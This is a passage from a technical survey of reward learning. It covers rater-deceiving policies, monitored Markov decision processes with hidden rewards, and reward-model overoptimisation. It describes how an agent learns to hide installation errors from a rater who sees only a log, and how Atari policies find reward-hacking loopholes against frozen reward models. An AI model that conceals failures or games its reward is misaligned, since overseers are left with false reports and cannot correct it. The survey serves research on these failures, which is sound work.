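A policy shows *deceptive inflation* when it looks better to raters than the truly best policy does and raters overestimate it more. Suppose an agent installs software, and the rater sees only a log. The installation succeeds half the time, which is worth 6, and a failure with a visible error is worth −5. The agent can also hide errors, which makes a failure worth −6 because the user discovers it later. When the log shows neither success nor an error, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90%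 chance that the agent never tried, which is worth 0. A hidden failure therefore looks like −0.6. On average, installing without hiding errors is worth 0.5 and looks like 0.5. Hiding errors is worth 0 but looks like 2.7, so the agent learns to hide them.

*Overjustification* means that the policy reduces how much raters underestimate its work, but achieves less than the best policy. Suppose a second installation always succeeds and normally leaves no message in the log. It is worth 5, or 4 if the agent fills the log with details that the user doesn't want. A rater who sees no message thinks there is only a 20% chance that the agent installed anything, so they value the installation at 20% of 5, which is 1. A detailed log proves that the agent did the work, so the rater values that installation at 4, and the policy learns to produce detailed logs.

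The rater was too trusting in the first example and too suspicious in the second, so telling raters to distrust silent logs could replace one failure with the other. In the first example, hiding errors would still be rewarded unless the rater believed that more than 83% of silent logs hid a failure.

Another approach is to model what the rater believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes assigning feedback to the behaviour the person thought they saw. If a robot hand only appears to grasp a ball, approval should count in favour of grasping, not of the misleading pose. Lang and colleagues tried a version of this in four small simulations, using their own installation examples and a known model of the rater's beliefs. The adjusted method found the best policy in three of the four, once by luck, while the standard method found it in none. In practice,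 developers would have to estimate the rater's beliefs, which differ from person to person.

### What better labels cannot repair

Even a perfect model of the rater may not be enough to determine the reward. In the original software example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent has arranged to hide errors. The rater's choices therefore determine only an average value for the two cases, and a reward that strongly favours hiding errors can fit any number of comparisons as well as the true reward does. Showing the rater something that distinguishes the cases, such as the commands the agent ran, would fix this.

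Accurate labels also provide no reliable information about behaviour that nobody compared. Ibarz and colleagues found this in Private Eye, an Atari game that is hard to explore. They first trained a policy to imitate an expert, then continued training it with correct comparisons of its own play, which seriously damaged its performance. They prevented the damage by adding pairs in which the software automatically labelled an expert's clip as better than one of the policy's early clips, which gave the reward model examples of good play. The same method hurt performance in Breakout, where the expert had played badly and the automatic labels were often wrong.

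Better labels also cannot determine how much weight each person's preferences should have. Even if developers knew exactly what every rater wanted, they would still have to choose between giving everyone the answer most raters prefer and varying the answer by user.

Some researchers want the system to track which rewards remain possible instead of committing to one. Dragan thinks this would help when a reward model has picked up an accidental pattern, because the uncertainty would show that the data did not determine which reward was correct. It would not help with systematically biased feedback, which can make the wrong reward look certain.

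## Environments where the reward cannot be observed

Accurate labels don't help in situations that nobody can label. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that learns from its owner's feedback and from sensors around the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, nobody penalises it, but the spill is just as unwelcome as if the owner had been there. Recording the missing penalty as zero would treat the spill as harmless.

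### Four kinds of missing feedback

Feedback can be scarce in several ways, and the household robot would need a different method for each.

| Kind of reward | What the robot receives | How it can learn the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | A number after every action, but 0 until the whole house is clean | By exploring until it earns something |
| Costly | A number whenever it pays to have its work checked | By choosing what to pay for |
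| Observed in some places | A number only in rooms with sensors | Directly in those rooms, by extrapolation elsewhere |
| Never observed | No number anywhere | Only from outside knowledge |

A robot with a sparse reward may work for a long time before it receives any, but each zero is correct and the robot can learn from it. When the reward is unobserved, the robot still sees where it is and what has happened, including the water on the floor, but it doesn't see the reward, so it cannot learn even that an action was worthless.

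*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discussed an early version of the problem under the name semi-supervised reinforcement learning. It suggested an experiment on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, in which the agent sees its reward in only a random 10% of episodes. The experiment would test whether the agent can still learn nearly as quickly as it would if it saw its reward in every episode.

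Because the 10% of episodes that are scored are chosen at random, a situation that comes up in 100 episodes has about a 1 in 38,000 chance (0.9¹⁰⁰) of never being scored. But if the only sensor is in the kitchen, a situation that arises only in the bedroom will never be scored, however long training lasts.

### Paying to see the reward

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper first presented in 2016, studied agents that incur a fixed penalty each time they observe a reward. In one of their examples, a clinical trial, the reward is the patient's outcome, and measuring it takes an expensive test. At each step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to observe the reward. It aims to maximise the total of all rewards, observed or not, minus the penalties. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*,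 compare this to active learning, in which an algorithm decides whether to have the next data point labelled.

In the simplest version, the agent repeatedly chooses between a few options, such as treatments, whose average rewards it does not know. Over n rounds, it tries to minimise its expected total loss,

E[ (μ* − R₁ + cQ₁) + … + (μ* − Rₙ + cQₙ) ]

where μ* is the average reward of the best option, R is the reward earned in each round, c is the cost of seeing it, and Q is 1 in rounds when the agent pays and 0 otherwise.

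Suppose one of two treatments is better by 0.1 per patient, and finding out which takes 100 tests that cost 2 each, or 200 in total. With 10,000 patients to treat, choosing a treatment by tossing a coin would lose 500 on average, so the tests are worth buying. With 1,000 patients, the coin toss would lose only 50 on average, which is less than the cost of the tests.

Krueger and colleagues show that the best strategy in this simple setting is to pay to see the reward for a number of rounds and then stop for good. After a round without paying, the agent has the same information and less time to use anything new, so a test that was not worth its price in that round will not be worth it in the next. This assumes that the options' average rewards never change. An agent that has stopped paying would not notice if a treatment became less effective.

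Deciding when to stop testing is difficult because one more test rarely changes which treatment looks best, so a rule that values each test separately will stop too early. In tasks with many states, the agent should also avoid requesting information it cannot use. For example, every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing the reward for that position would not help a player choose a move.

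Optimistic exploration, a common method, also fails when rewards are hidden. An *optimistic* agent assumes that everything it has not tried is highly rewarding, and lowers its estimates when the rewards turn out to be lower. In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) place such an agent in a corridor with a small coin close by, a large coin at the far end and a button that makes the coins' rewards visible but carries a penalty. The agent collects the nearby coin without pushing the button. It sees no reward, so its estimate stays high and it makes the same choice next time. It never pushes the button or learns that the other coin is worth more. Sparse rewards are not the cause, because the agent would still fail if the empty squares gave frequent, informative rewards.

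### An environment, a monitor and an agent

Active reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can always see a reward by accepting a penalty. But a robot's owner may be at work and unable to give feedback, or a sensor may need to be switched on first. Parisi and colleagues therefore extend the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Their *monitored* Markov decision process adds a second process, the monitor, with its own states, actions and rewards. The monitor's state might record whether a sensor is on, its actions might include asking for feedback, and its reward is often negative.

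At each step, the agent acts on the environment and, where it can, on the monitor. The environment generates a reward. The monitor then either passes on a number or returns the symbol ⊥, which means that the reward is unobservable. The agent's task is to maximise

E[ (r₁ + m₁) + γ(r₂ + m₂) + γ²(r₃ + m₃) + … ]

where r is the environment's reward, m is the monitor's reward and γ is the discount factor. Every r counts, including those the agent never sees.

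The monitor affects what the agent sees but not what its behaviour is worth, so the robot gains nothing by disabling a sensor. The spill cannot always be treated as an ordinary problem with a delayed penalty that arrives when the owner comes home, because the water may dry first and the penalty would then never arrive.

An agent that records missing rewards as zero can mistake a loss for a gain. In one example, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C. A round trip between A and B has one step worth −10 and another worth +2, for a total of −8. A round trip between B and C has steps worth −1 and +1, for a total of 0, so it is the better choice. Monitoring is free but optional. If the agent asks for monitoring on the +2 step but not on the −10 step, the trip between A and B appears to earn 2.

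Parisi and colleagues found the same fault in experiments on a nine-square grid, with rewards of 1 for the goal, −10 for penalty squares and −0.2 for each monitored step. The agent that recorded missing rewards as zero walked over the penalty squares unmonitored and asked for monitoring only when it was about to reach the goal. A second agent did not learn from steps with missing rewards and ended up asking for monitoring at every step. A third kept a table of the average reward it had seen for each action in each square, used that average whenever the reward was missing, and learned to avoid the penalties and reach the goal without asking for monitoring. The table is a very simple reward model, and it works here because the agent can see every reward at some point.

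### Solvable, unsolvable and hopeless problems

An agent cannot distinguish two problems if, whatever policy it follows, both produce the same observations with the same probabilities. Parisi and colleagues call a problem *solvable* if at least one policy is the best in every problem that the agent cannot distinguish from it. In symbols,

Π*(p₁) ∩ Π*(p₂) ∩ … ≠ ∅

where p₁, p₂ and so on are those problems and Π*(p) is the set of best policies for problem p.

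Suppose the monitor never shows the reward for one square on a grid. The best policy crosses the square if the reward is +1 and goes round it if the reward is −1. No policy is best in both cases, so the problem is *unsolvable*. The agent can still learn something useful, for example that walking to a visible goal is better than wandering. A problem is *hopeless* if the agent can learn nothing about the environment's reward, as when the monitor never shows any of it, so any policy might be the best.

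Parisi and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the best policy if there are finitely many states and actions and three other conditions hold. The agent must be able to reach every state from every other, the monitor must show each of the environment's rewards under some circumstances, and it must never show a false one. The second condition resembles the full coverage that the theory of error–regret mismatch requires. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, consider the second condition too strict for real tasks because, for example, human supervisors may never be available in the evening. They say that a problem is unsolvable if even one reward can never be observed. By the definition above, this is true only if that reward could change which policy is best. The reward for the starting position in chess, for example,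 could not.

For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour and colleagues use the policy that does best if every reward the agent can never see is as low as possible. In their example, going right leads to a snake, going up leads to gold bars, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent can never see the result of going left, so it takes the gold. If the chest was on the left, the agent ends up with less than it could have had.

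The agent should not stop looking for a reward too soon, because a reward it has not yet seen may be hard to observe rather than impossible to observe. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate between the cautious policy and one that searches for unseen rewards. They prove an upper bound on how much experience the agent needs to perform almost as well as the best cautious policy.

### A robot that waters plants

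A neural network produces a score for every situation, including those in which the agent has never seen a reward, whereas a table of rewards has no entry for them. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) tested the consequences in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, using a simulated robot that waters plants.

The robot moves around a 10-by-10 grid containing eight plants, each of which is dry, partly dry or wet. Watering a dry or partly dry plant earns 1 point, watering a wet one loses 1, and spilling water on the floor loses 0.2. At each step, there is a 5% chance that one plant dries by one level. An episode lasts 100 steps. The grid has more than 10²¹ possible states, far too many to list in a table.

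The researchers trained a reward model on the rewards that the monitor showed and used its predictions to train the policy. The rewards were exact numbers, with no human error or bias, so any mistakes the model made about hidden rewards were failures of generalisation.

In the first experiment, the robot could ask for monitoring anywhere, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. With a reward model, it came close to the best possible performance and soon stopped asking. When the researchers recorded missing rewards as zero, it asked for monitoring all the time, partly because watering a dry plant appeared to be worth 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without it. This does not explain why the robot also asked for monitoring while it was only walking, so the way the network generalised probably played a part. When training ignored steps with missing rewards, the robot asked only when watering. These two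 simpler methods failed in roughly the opposite ways from how they failed on the nine-square grid.

The reward model's advantage may not last. In longer runs, performance fell after about six million steps and the robot began asking for monitoring again. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect that the networks gradually lost their ability to adapt, but they describe the evidence as preliminary.

### The half-monitored room

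In the second experiment, the monitor showed rewards only in the left half of the room, and the robot could not ask for more. The problem is formally unsolvable, because the robot would observe the same things in a room where the plants on the right should stay dry. Even so, the robot watered plants properly in both halves and earned about the same reward in each. When missing rewards counted as zero, it completely neglected the plants on the right.

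The reward model's inputs help explain this success. The robot sees an 11-by-11 window centred on itself, so a nearby plant looks the same in either half of the room, apart from the position of the walls. The reward model also receives no information about whether monitoring is on. This builds in the assumption, correct here, that monitoring does not affect the reward.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling measured how well the rewards transferred with a ratio,

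(mean squared error where the reward is hidden) / (mean squared error where the reward is visible)

A ratio near 1 means the reward model is about as accurate in the hidden region as in the visible one. In this room, the ratio was 1.004.

### Cacti in the unmonitored half

The third experiment added four cacti to the right half of the room, where the monitor never showed a reward. Watering a cactus reduced the reward by 1 point. The robot watered the cacti about as often as it watered ordinary plants.

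The reward model's input distinguishes ordinary plants from cacti. It uses three numbers to describe what is in each square: [1,1,0] for an ordinary plant, [0,1,1] for a cactus and [0,0,0] for bare floor. But the left half contained only ordinary plants and floor, so several simple rules fit everything the monitor showed there.

| Possible rule for watering | Ordinary plant | Bare floor | Cactus |
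|---|---|---|---|
| Water if the first number is 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Water if the second number is 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Water if any number is 1 | Yes | No | Yes |

The first rule fit the visible rewards no better than the other two, and the network learned something closer to those two. As with the feeding robot's spoon, more data from the same region would not have helped.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling report a ratio of more than two billion for this experiment, but the ratio is a poor measure of the size of the error. The model's error on visible rewards had fallen almost to zero, and dividing by a number that small can produce almost any result. The reported uncertainty is thousands of times larger than the ratio. If the hidden error stayed at 0.4 while the visible error fell from 0.004 to 0.0004, the ratio would rise from 100 to 1,000, even though the model had become no worse at judging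 cacti. Developers also need the hidden rewards to calculate the ratio, so they could not use it as a warning in a real task where they lacked those rewards.

### A more cautious policy

The fourth experiment, called the botanical garden, had ordinary plants and cacti in both halves, so the monitor showed rewards for both. The right half also contained unfamiliar plants, described by the five remaining three-digit combinations of ones and zeros.

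The researchers trained 500 reward models on the same visible rewards, each from a different random start. They repeatedly drew ten of these models and trained a policy on either the average of all ten scores, the average of the lowest five, or the lowest score alone. Using only the lower scores makes an action less attractive if even a few models give it a low score.

The table shows how many times per episode the policies watered each kind of plant, averaged over 30 runs.

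| Plant | One reward model | Average of ten | Lowest five of ten | Lowest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| Unfamiliar, [1,0,0] | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Unfamiliar, [1,1,1] | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Unfamiliar, [0,1,0] | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Unfamiliar, [0,0,1] and [1,0,1] | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

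With one reward model, the robot watered the [1,0,0] plant about as often as ordinary ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that this plant looked like a "super-plant" because its description is the exact opposite of a cactus's. The whole pattern would result from a simple rule of subtracting the third number from the first and watering if the result is positive. That rule works for every plant in the monitored half, but the data do not show whether it is right for the others.

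The most cautious policy watered the [1,0,0] plant about a fifth as often as the policy trained on one model. Most of this reduction came from using ten models rather than from caution, since averaging their scores had already cut watering from 4.01 to 1.23. Using the lowest score instead of the average cut it by a further 39%, and cut the watering of ordinary plants by about 12%. The fivefold reduction is only a rough estimate because the starting figure of 4.01 has a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02.

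Less watering is better only if the unfamiliar plants do not need water, because the cautious policy lets them dry out if they do. The researchers did not test the cautious method in the room where every cactus was out of the monitor's view. The method depends on reward models disagreeing about unfamiliar things, as the 500 models did here. In the cactus experiment, robots from ten separate training runs watered cacti, on average, about as often as plants, which suggests that many of their reward models made the same mistake. If so, taking the lowest score would have helped less.

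### Which outside assumptions could help

The robot makes the same inference in the half-monitored room as it does with the cacti. It learns from the rewards it can see, uses them to predict the rewards it can't, and acts on those predictions. Suppose a second version of the cactus room had the robot earning 1 point for watering a cactus instead of losing 1. The monitor would show the same rewards in both versions, so any learning method would behave the same way in both and do badly in at least one.

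The plants in the half-monitored room present the same problem. The robot succeeded there because the hidden rewards happened to follow the same pattern as the visible ones, but it had no way to check that they did. Mohammedalamen and Bowling acknowledge that success depends on how regular the reward is, how the inputs describe the environment, and how the network generalises.

The one difference the robot can observe is that a cactus looks new, but novelty does not show whether the reward has changed. An ordinary plant beside the right-hand wall also looks slightly new, and it still needs water. A plant that looks entirely familiar could be one the owner wants kept dry.

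Choosing one extrapolation over another therefore requires an assumption that does not come from the observations. The assumptions below would lead to different behaviour in the unmonitored half.

| Assumption | Ordinary plants | Cacti |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring does not change the reward | Water them | No guidance |
| Things that look partly alike have similar rewards | Water them | Water them, wrongly |
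| Every hidden reward is as low as possible | Stay away | Stay away |
| Cacti need little water | No guidance | Leave them dry |

The first assumption is the easiest to defend, because an owner who dislikes spills dislikes them just as much when away from home. But it covers only situations the robot has also encountered while monitored. Parisi and colleagues imagine a robot that is never monitored while it waters plants but is penalised for spilling water while it washes dishes. To learn not to spill water near the plants either, it would also have to assume that the two kinds of spill are alike.

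Under the worst-case assumption, the robot protects the cacti but no longer succeeds with the ordinary plants. If the assumption were applied separately to each hidden reward, it would keep the robot out of the right half, because even walking there might carry the lowest possible reward. The approach with many reward models is less extreme because it still uses the networks' extrapolations when most of them agree.

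The robot would solve the problem if it knew that cacti need little water and could recognise a cactus. If overwatered plants turned brown and the robot had received penalties for brown plants in the monitored half, it might also learn from a cactus that turned brown in the unmonitored half. This would work only if the owner objected to the damage rather than to the watering itself.

As with the spoon, a single well-chosen example, such as a cactus in the monitored half, would contradict the wrong rule. But someone would first have to suspect that cacti need different treatment.

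## Optimising a reward model after the labels stop

If people judge what the policy does while it learns, they can find useful examples without suspecting a problem in advance. An owner who saw the robot watering a cactus would notice the mistake, and a comparison could help correct it. This kind of correction ends when labelling ends. The standard method for language models trains the policy against a *frozen reward model*, which receives no new feedback during that training.

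### How a small error grows

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that apologise. Suppose such a model overrates these answers by half a point, and 2% of the starting policy's answers contain a needless apology. The fault would be hard to detect in the labelled answers because so few of them apologise.

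Training then makes apologies more common because they score higher. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of an apology by about 150, so roughly 75% of its answers apologise. Most of the policy's answers are now of a kind that was rare in the comparisons. A person comparing two such answers would choose the plainer one, and refitting the reward model to that choice would lower its score for apologies. When the reward model is frozen, nobody makes that comparison, so the average score rises while the answers get worse.

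Optimisation also selects for random errors. Suppose 100 answers are equally good, and their scores contain random errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring answer is overrated by about 2.5 on average.

### Early evidence from games and robots

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when all the comparisons come from the start of training. A simulated judge supplied the labels, so they were correct. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

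"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" attributes failures after labelling stops to the policy visiting different states as it learns, so a reward model fitted to early play captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player often misses the ball and rarely wins a point, so its clips probably give the reward model much more information about losing points than about scoring them.

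The reward model in this test was frozen and had also seen only poor play. Ibarz and colleagues separated these two factors in 2018. They took the reward models from their most successful Atari runs, which had received all 6,800 labels during training, froze them, and used each one to train a new policy from scratch. Each new policy had a finished reward model from the start, which should have made its task easier.

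The policy trained on the frozen reward model did not do significantly better than the original policy in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed, because the policy had found loopholes that the original policy had not exploited. Scores also sometimes dropped while labelling continued, especially with noisy labels, but they recovered. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen feedback. When labelling continues, an exploit that becomes common soon appears in the clips that people compare, and their choices lower its reward.

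McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) made this kind of retraining their main test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They call it a *relearning failure* when a reward model's original policy does well but a new policy trained on the same reward model does badly. Using HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, they collected 2,000 comparisons from a simulated judge in each run. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, for a total of one million to eight million steps. They trained ten reward models for each setting and five new policies on each reward model.

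Longer training improved the original policy but worsened the new policies trained on its reward model. A good original policy produces mostly good clips, so the comparisons contained little information about bad running or how to improve it. A new policy starts out running badly, and McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model guided it poorly at that stage. Feedback can therefore be missing for behaviour the original policy has outgrown, as well as for behaviour it has not yet reached.

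The errors were directly visible on a 20-by-20 grid, where a wall with a narrow gap divided an inside half from an outside half. The agent earned reward by staying inside. Because the original policies did this, few comparisons came from the outside half, and some reward models scored squares there higher than any square inside. Some new policies trained on a single reward model did much better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing. Averaging five reward models prevented these failures. On a smaller grid, training the original policy for longer did not noticeably harm the new ones, so the HalfCheetah result may not be general.

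A developer who needs only one policy could keep the original and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this objection, but argue that such a method has learned a policy rather than a reward function. The objection is also weaker for chatbots, because their developers usually fit a reward model to one policy's answers and then use it to train another policy. In this respect, ordinary chatbot training is closer to the relearning test than to the original run.

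### The rise and fall of the true reward

These experiments show that the true reward can fall, but not how soon or how far. Measuring that would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of those labels. The researchers then optimised policies against the smaller models and used the gold model to measure the true reward.

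They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The policy itself does not change, but the selected answers have a KL divergence from its usual answers of

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. The other way was reinforcement learning, usually without a KL penalty. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gain in gold score was close to

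best-of-n: d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: d (α − β log d)

Here α controls the early gain and β the later decline, and their values differ between the formulas. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, where the gain is 1.25. Beyond that point the gain shrinks even though the small reward model's score continues to rise, which is called overoptimisation.

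Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, then tested it for n up to 60,000, where it predicted the results well. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after trying several others. It does not hold near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The curves are averages, and the results for single prompts are much less regular. The table shows the answers that a small reward model selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

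| Answers to choose from | Selected answer | Small model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling reply about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A description of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The reward model picked the right answer out of ten, but picked nonsense when there were a hundred. The gold model is a convenient stand-in for human judgement, but it makes mistakes too, and it also scored the pothole above the sponge.

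### What moves the peak

The gold score declined less with larger reward models. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a single value of α could fit every size of reward model, so the whole benefit of size came from a smaller β. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

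Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not overoptimise the reward model sooner. Both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about as large for both. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

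A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, which only determined how far the divergence grew. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

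### Why the true reward falls

Random error alone would not produce the fall. If a score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then

expected gain in true reward = gain in score × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true reward and N the variance of the noise. When the two are equal, half of every gain in score is real. The policy is then less good than its score suggests, but more optimisation always makes it better.

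For the true reward to fall, the errors must behave differently. Extreme errors might be common enough to dominate the highest scores, as in the heavy-tailed case that Kwa and colleagues studied. Gao and colleagues think the true reward falls mainly because the link between score and quality weakens outside the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the labelled range, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. On this reading, α includes the loss to random noise, and β mostly measures reward misgeneralisation.

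The gold-model design leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. It may also make the small models look more reliable than they would be with human labels, because reward models of the same family probably share some errors.

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model to freeze, but its labels also stop before training begins. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this method and two related ones on summarisation, with policies of three sizes and GPT-4 as the judge. With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the KL limit was loose, the policies were often at their best after training on only 25% of the data. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, although a quadratic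 in d fitted about as well.

The largest policy, with 6.9 billion parameters, was less prone to the decline than the smallest. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so length was not the only feature the policies exploited. These methods never use a reward model to score new answers during training, so part of the mechanism must be different. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to comparisons that do not fully determine the policy's behaviour.

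### How far a fixed set of comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of dataset size. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. Its model has M comparisons and a KL budget K, which limits how far the policy may move from its starting point. In this model, the gain in true reward grows as the square root of either log M or K, whichever is smaller.

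The model contains a large number of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share p of the answers is relevant to any given prompt. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards. The researchers prove that

gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The part with K follows from a general inequality about probability distributions. Under the starting policy, the reward of the chosen answer is a random draw from the normal distribution. A policy within the KL budget can make high rewards more likely, but only by so much. For every positive number t, the inequality gives

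gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Doubling this limit requires four times the KL budget.

The part with M comes from counting the answers that were compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and about 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. A policy can do no better than pick the best of the 2pM, and the expected maximum of m draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m). The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of gaining nothing. This argument holds however developers fit the reward model, and label noise cannot raise the limit.

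Suppose there are 300,000 comparisons and one answer in 1,000 is relevant to a prompt. Then 2pM is 600, and with a large enough KL budget the limit is

√(2 × log 601) ≈ 3.6

standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons raise it to about 4.2, and a hundred times as many to about 4.7. The limit for 300,000 comparisons needs a KL budget of about 6.4, equivalent to picking the best of about 1,600 answers. In this model, a larger budget cannot improve the policy further unless people compare more answers.

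These figures are upper bounds rather than forecasts. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can achieve the same kind of growth if people compare every pair within a chosen set of answers. But that guarantee requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, which in this example would take 8 million comparisons.

### Testing the new law

The experiment followed the gold-model design with larger models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled the training data for reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, with 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers made smaller datasets, down to 600 comparisons, by using fewer prompts. They tested each reward model on 128 other prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached.

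The table shows how well four curves fitted these peaks for the smallest reward model, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Growth proportional to | Correct labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. √(log M) and log M fitted almost equally well for this reward model, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels, about a third of which were wrong. With correct labels and the two larger reward models, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M. The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with an idealised form of training under a KL penalty.

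The experiment supports the shape of the curve more than the explanation for it. In the proof, a policy gains only by choosing answers that people have compared. The experiment tested only replies to new prompts, so the gains must have come from the reward models' ability to generalise, which the theory represents with a single number, p. The gold scores also departed from a normal distribution, with a skew towards low values on four prompts that the researchers examined.

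The theory also does little to explain the fall after the peak. Because it assumes that rewards are independent, a sensible reward model would give every uncompared answer an average score, and optimising too hard would waste effort without making the policy worse. Real networks extrapolate, and they score some of these answers too high. The law therefore describes how much a fixed dataset can achieve, and misgeneralisation can reduce the result further. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or with full policy training.

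### Fresh labels

The proof assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the answers' rewards. Comparisons of the current policy's answers break this assumption, because earlier labels have already guided the policy towards better answers. In these comparisons, people also see the answers that the reward model may be overrating.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose developers divide training into k rounds, each covering a distance d/k, and fit a new reward model to fresh labels before each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains

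(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k))

and all k rounds together gain

d (α − β log d) + β d log k

The last term is the benefit of the fresh labels. With α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 5, a single frozen reward model gives a gain of about 3.4, while four rounds give about 4.8. The estimate grows without limit as k increases, so it cannot hold for very large k. It also implies that fresh labels reduce only the part of the loss that β measures, and that the part caused by random noise, which lowers α, would remain.

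More recent work supports frequent updates. The system in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy, using choices from a simulated judge. It outperformed both training on a fixed set of comparisons and versions that updated the policy from new choices without a reward model. Earlier methods of this kind collapsed after a certain number of batches, even though they received fresh labels. A small change to how the policy learns prevented the collapse.

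New labels can also have limited benefit because people can correct an exploit only after it appears in the answers they judge. If an exploit occurs in one answer in 1,000, a batch of 500 has about a 40% chance of containing it. Rare exploits may therefore take longer to appear than common ones, even if they are dangerous.

Human judgements are also expensive, so some researchers update the reward model without them. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the policy generates several answers to each prompt, and the reward model uses the group to adjust its scoring before it scores them for policy training. The method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations, which looked different when the policy was exploiting the reward. Signals like these can show that the policy's answers have changed, but only judgement from outside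 the two models can establish whether people would prefer the new answers.

### Reweighting old labels

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) try to get more out of the comparisons developers already have. They start from the fact that a reward model usually cannot match the true reward everywhere, so the best achievable fit depends on which answers matter most.

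Once the policy has moved, a frozen reward model can fail in the same way as a straight line fitted to the curve y = x². The best line for x between 0 and 1 is never wrong by more than 0.17 in that range, but at x = 3 it gives 2.8 when the correct value is 9. Unlimited data between 0 and 1 would not change the line. For the same reason, Ackermann and colleagues conclude that standard training may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons. This particular problem would disappear if the reward model could represent the true reward exactly and the data covered every answer.

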